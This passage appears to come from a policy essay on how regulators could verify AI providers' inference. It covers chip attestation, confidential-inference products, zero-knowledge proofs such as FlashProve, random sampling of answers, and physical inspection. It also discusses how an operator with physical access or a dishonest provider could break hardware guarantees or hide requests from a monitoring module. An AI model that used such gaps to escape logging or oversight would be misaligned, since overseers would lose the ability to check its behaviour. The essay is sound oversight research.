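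Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has much of what attestation needs, including keys fused into it during manufacture and a start-up process that accepts only signed software. It also has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and power, which a regulator might use as a meter. Nvidia designed these counters for finding faults, and the chip's control software can access them. Ansari considers them good enough for a cooperative provider but weak against a dishonest one.

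One of the study's objections is probably out of date. Ansari reports, based on older sources, that isolation on AI chips did not yet work across several chips at once, which would rule out the largest models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI is now testing isolation with its most powerful models. These are unlikely to fit on a single chip.

In Ansari's September review, none of the four main vendors offered attestation with their AI models. That has started to change, mostly because business customers want to keep their data from the provider:

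| Provider | What it offers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private Inference, which keeps prompts and answers encrypted outside isolated hardware | Test with a small group of customers since 25 November, no published price |
| Cohere | Isolated processing in Model Vault, its service for businesses | Announced in September |
| Phala, NEAR AI and Venice | Attested services, mostly as smaller alternatives to the main providers | On sale |
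| Anthropic | A research paper on the approach | No product announced |

The table's sources are Miller; Kerner, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026); and 凤凰网, *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). A customer of a smaller provider can get attested inference today, but OpenAI's version is not on general sale.

These products have almost the opposite purpose to a monitoring module. Cohere plans to publish its software so that auditors can confirm it does not log, export or leak customers' data. A regulator would use the same kind of check to confirm that the software does keep a log. If private services spread before anyone adds a module to them, the regulator could have less access than it has now, because even the provider could not produce the text of a request.

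A companion to OpenAI's private service comes closer to what a regulator would need. It reviews requests for safety automatically, and OpenAI's staff can complete a review without seeing the content. Under an arrangement Anthropic announced in September, the data stays in the customer's own cloud account and automated warnings go to the customer. That suits a bank monitoring its own employees, but it would be useless against a customer who deliberately misuses the model, because that customer would receive the warnings.

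### Proofs that rely on no chip

A zero-knowledge proof offers similar evidence without special hardware. It is a mathematical proof that a computation was done correctly, and it can keep some of the inputs secret. The provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The provider can then prove that a given answer came from that model, and anyone can check the proof without trusting a chip maker.

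Until recently this was far too slow for large models. Ansari's September review put proofs for such models five to ten years away, but less than two months later Anthropic released a prototype, FlashProve. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that the prototype can prove 110 tokens a second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could reveal when a reseller has secretly substituted a cheaper model and help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

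The proofs still take a lot of computation. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day by Miller's figures. Proving all of them at 110 tokens a second per H100 would take about 2.6 million H100s. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes a description of FlashProve as "intermediate progress", which seems fair.

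A regulator wouldn't need a proof of every answer, however. It could pick answers at random after the provider has sent them. If a share *p* of all answers came from an unapproved model, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* would be:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of answers came from the wrong model, a sample of 300 would catch at least one of them about 95% of the time. Proving one answer in every thousand would increase the provider's computing by roughly 7% to 10%. The provider would have to keep the data needed for a later proof, and it must not be able to guess which answers the regulator will choose.

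These proofs have the same gaps as attestation. They cover the model's computation, so they don't show that a filter or logger was working unless the provider includes those steps in the proof. The regulator also can't sample requests it doesn't know about.

A certifier would need to check exactly what a proof covers. An earlier version of Beshane's receipt system included a zero-knowledge component, which Beshane removed because it had nothing to do with the policy decisions it accompanied. The released software had also failed to reproduce the performance reported for that version.

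### When the operator owns the machine

Researchers have published attacks that break the guarantees of some current chips when the attacker has physical possession of the machine, as an operator does. Chip makers developed these protections mainly for customers who rent space on shared computers and worry about the host's software or other tenants. A mandate would use them for the harder task of protecting a regulator's module from the operator itself. If a software update can fix a weakness, outsiders can refuse attestations from machines that lack the update. Weaknesses in the hardware may not be fixed until the next chip.

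Ansari answers that the protection can be imperfect as long as it makes cheating more expensive for a company than complying, and leaves traces for inspectors if a government cheats. A company trying to avoid a reporting duty is more likely to exploit weak software than to open up its chips, and existing chips can already resist much of that. Even a government would struggle to tamper with thousands of chips one by one, but a flaw planted during design or manufacturing would affect a whole production run.

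This argument is persuasive when a commercial provider wants to cheat on a large scale. Without sealed hardware, a few engineers could change what the log records. With it, the company would also need hardware specialists, and would have to keep them quiet while risking a very large fine. The argument is weaker if the provider wants to hide only a few sensitive requests, because it would not need thousands of compromised chips.

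Physical inspection is the most readily available remedy, and Ansari rates it as deployable now because it requires no new technology. Inspectors could compare the machines in a data centre with the registry and look for signs of tampering. There are far fewer large data centres than there are restaurants in Quebec, so frequent visits should be feasible. But inspectors can't be present all the time, and they would need much more expertise than someone checking a seal on a metal box.

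Those inspectors could check seals and enclosures for signs of tampering. In one design that Ansari reviews, a separate security processor sits with the AI chip inside a protected case, erases its secrets if it detects an intrusion, and can permanently disable the chip, so a false alarm could destroy expensive equipment. The designers are confident that some version will work, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and think a high standard of physical protection could take several years to achieve.

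Independent hosting avoids part of the problem by taking the machine away from the operator. Ansari describes a proposal to check records of AI training on a neutral cluster of computers that both sides trust, and a regulator could require something similar for the module or for sampled requests. Some providers already rely partly on outside hosts. Anthropic's Fable models, for instance, are also available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose staff control the buildings. Those companies aren't neutral, though, because they earn money from the models, and Google also runs its own models.

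Better chips would take longest. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. If work began in January 2027, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari advises governments to pay for this research before passing laws that depend on it.

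Owners would also have to replace new chips if the cryptography built into the hardware became insecure. Quebec had to retire most of its sales recorders for a similar reason.
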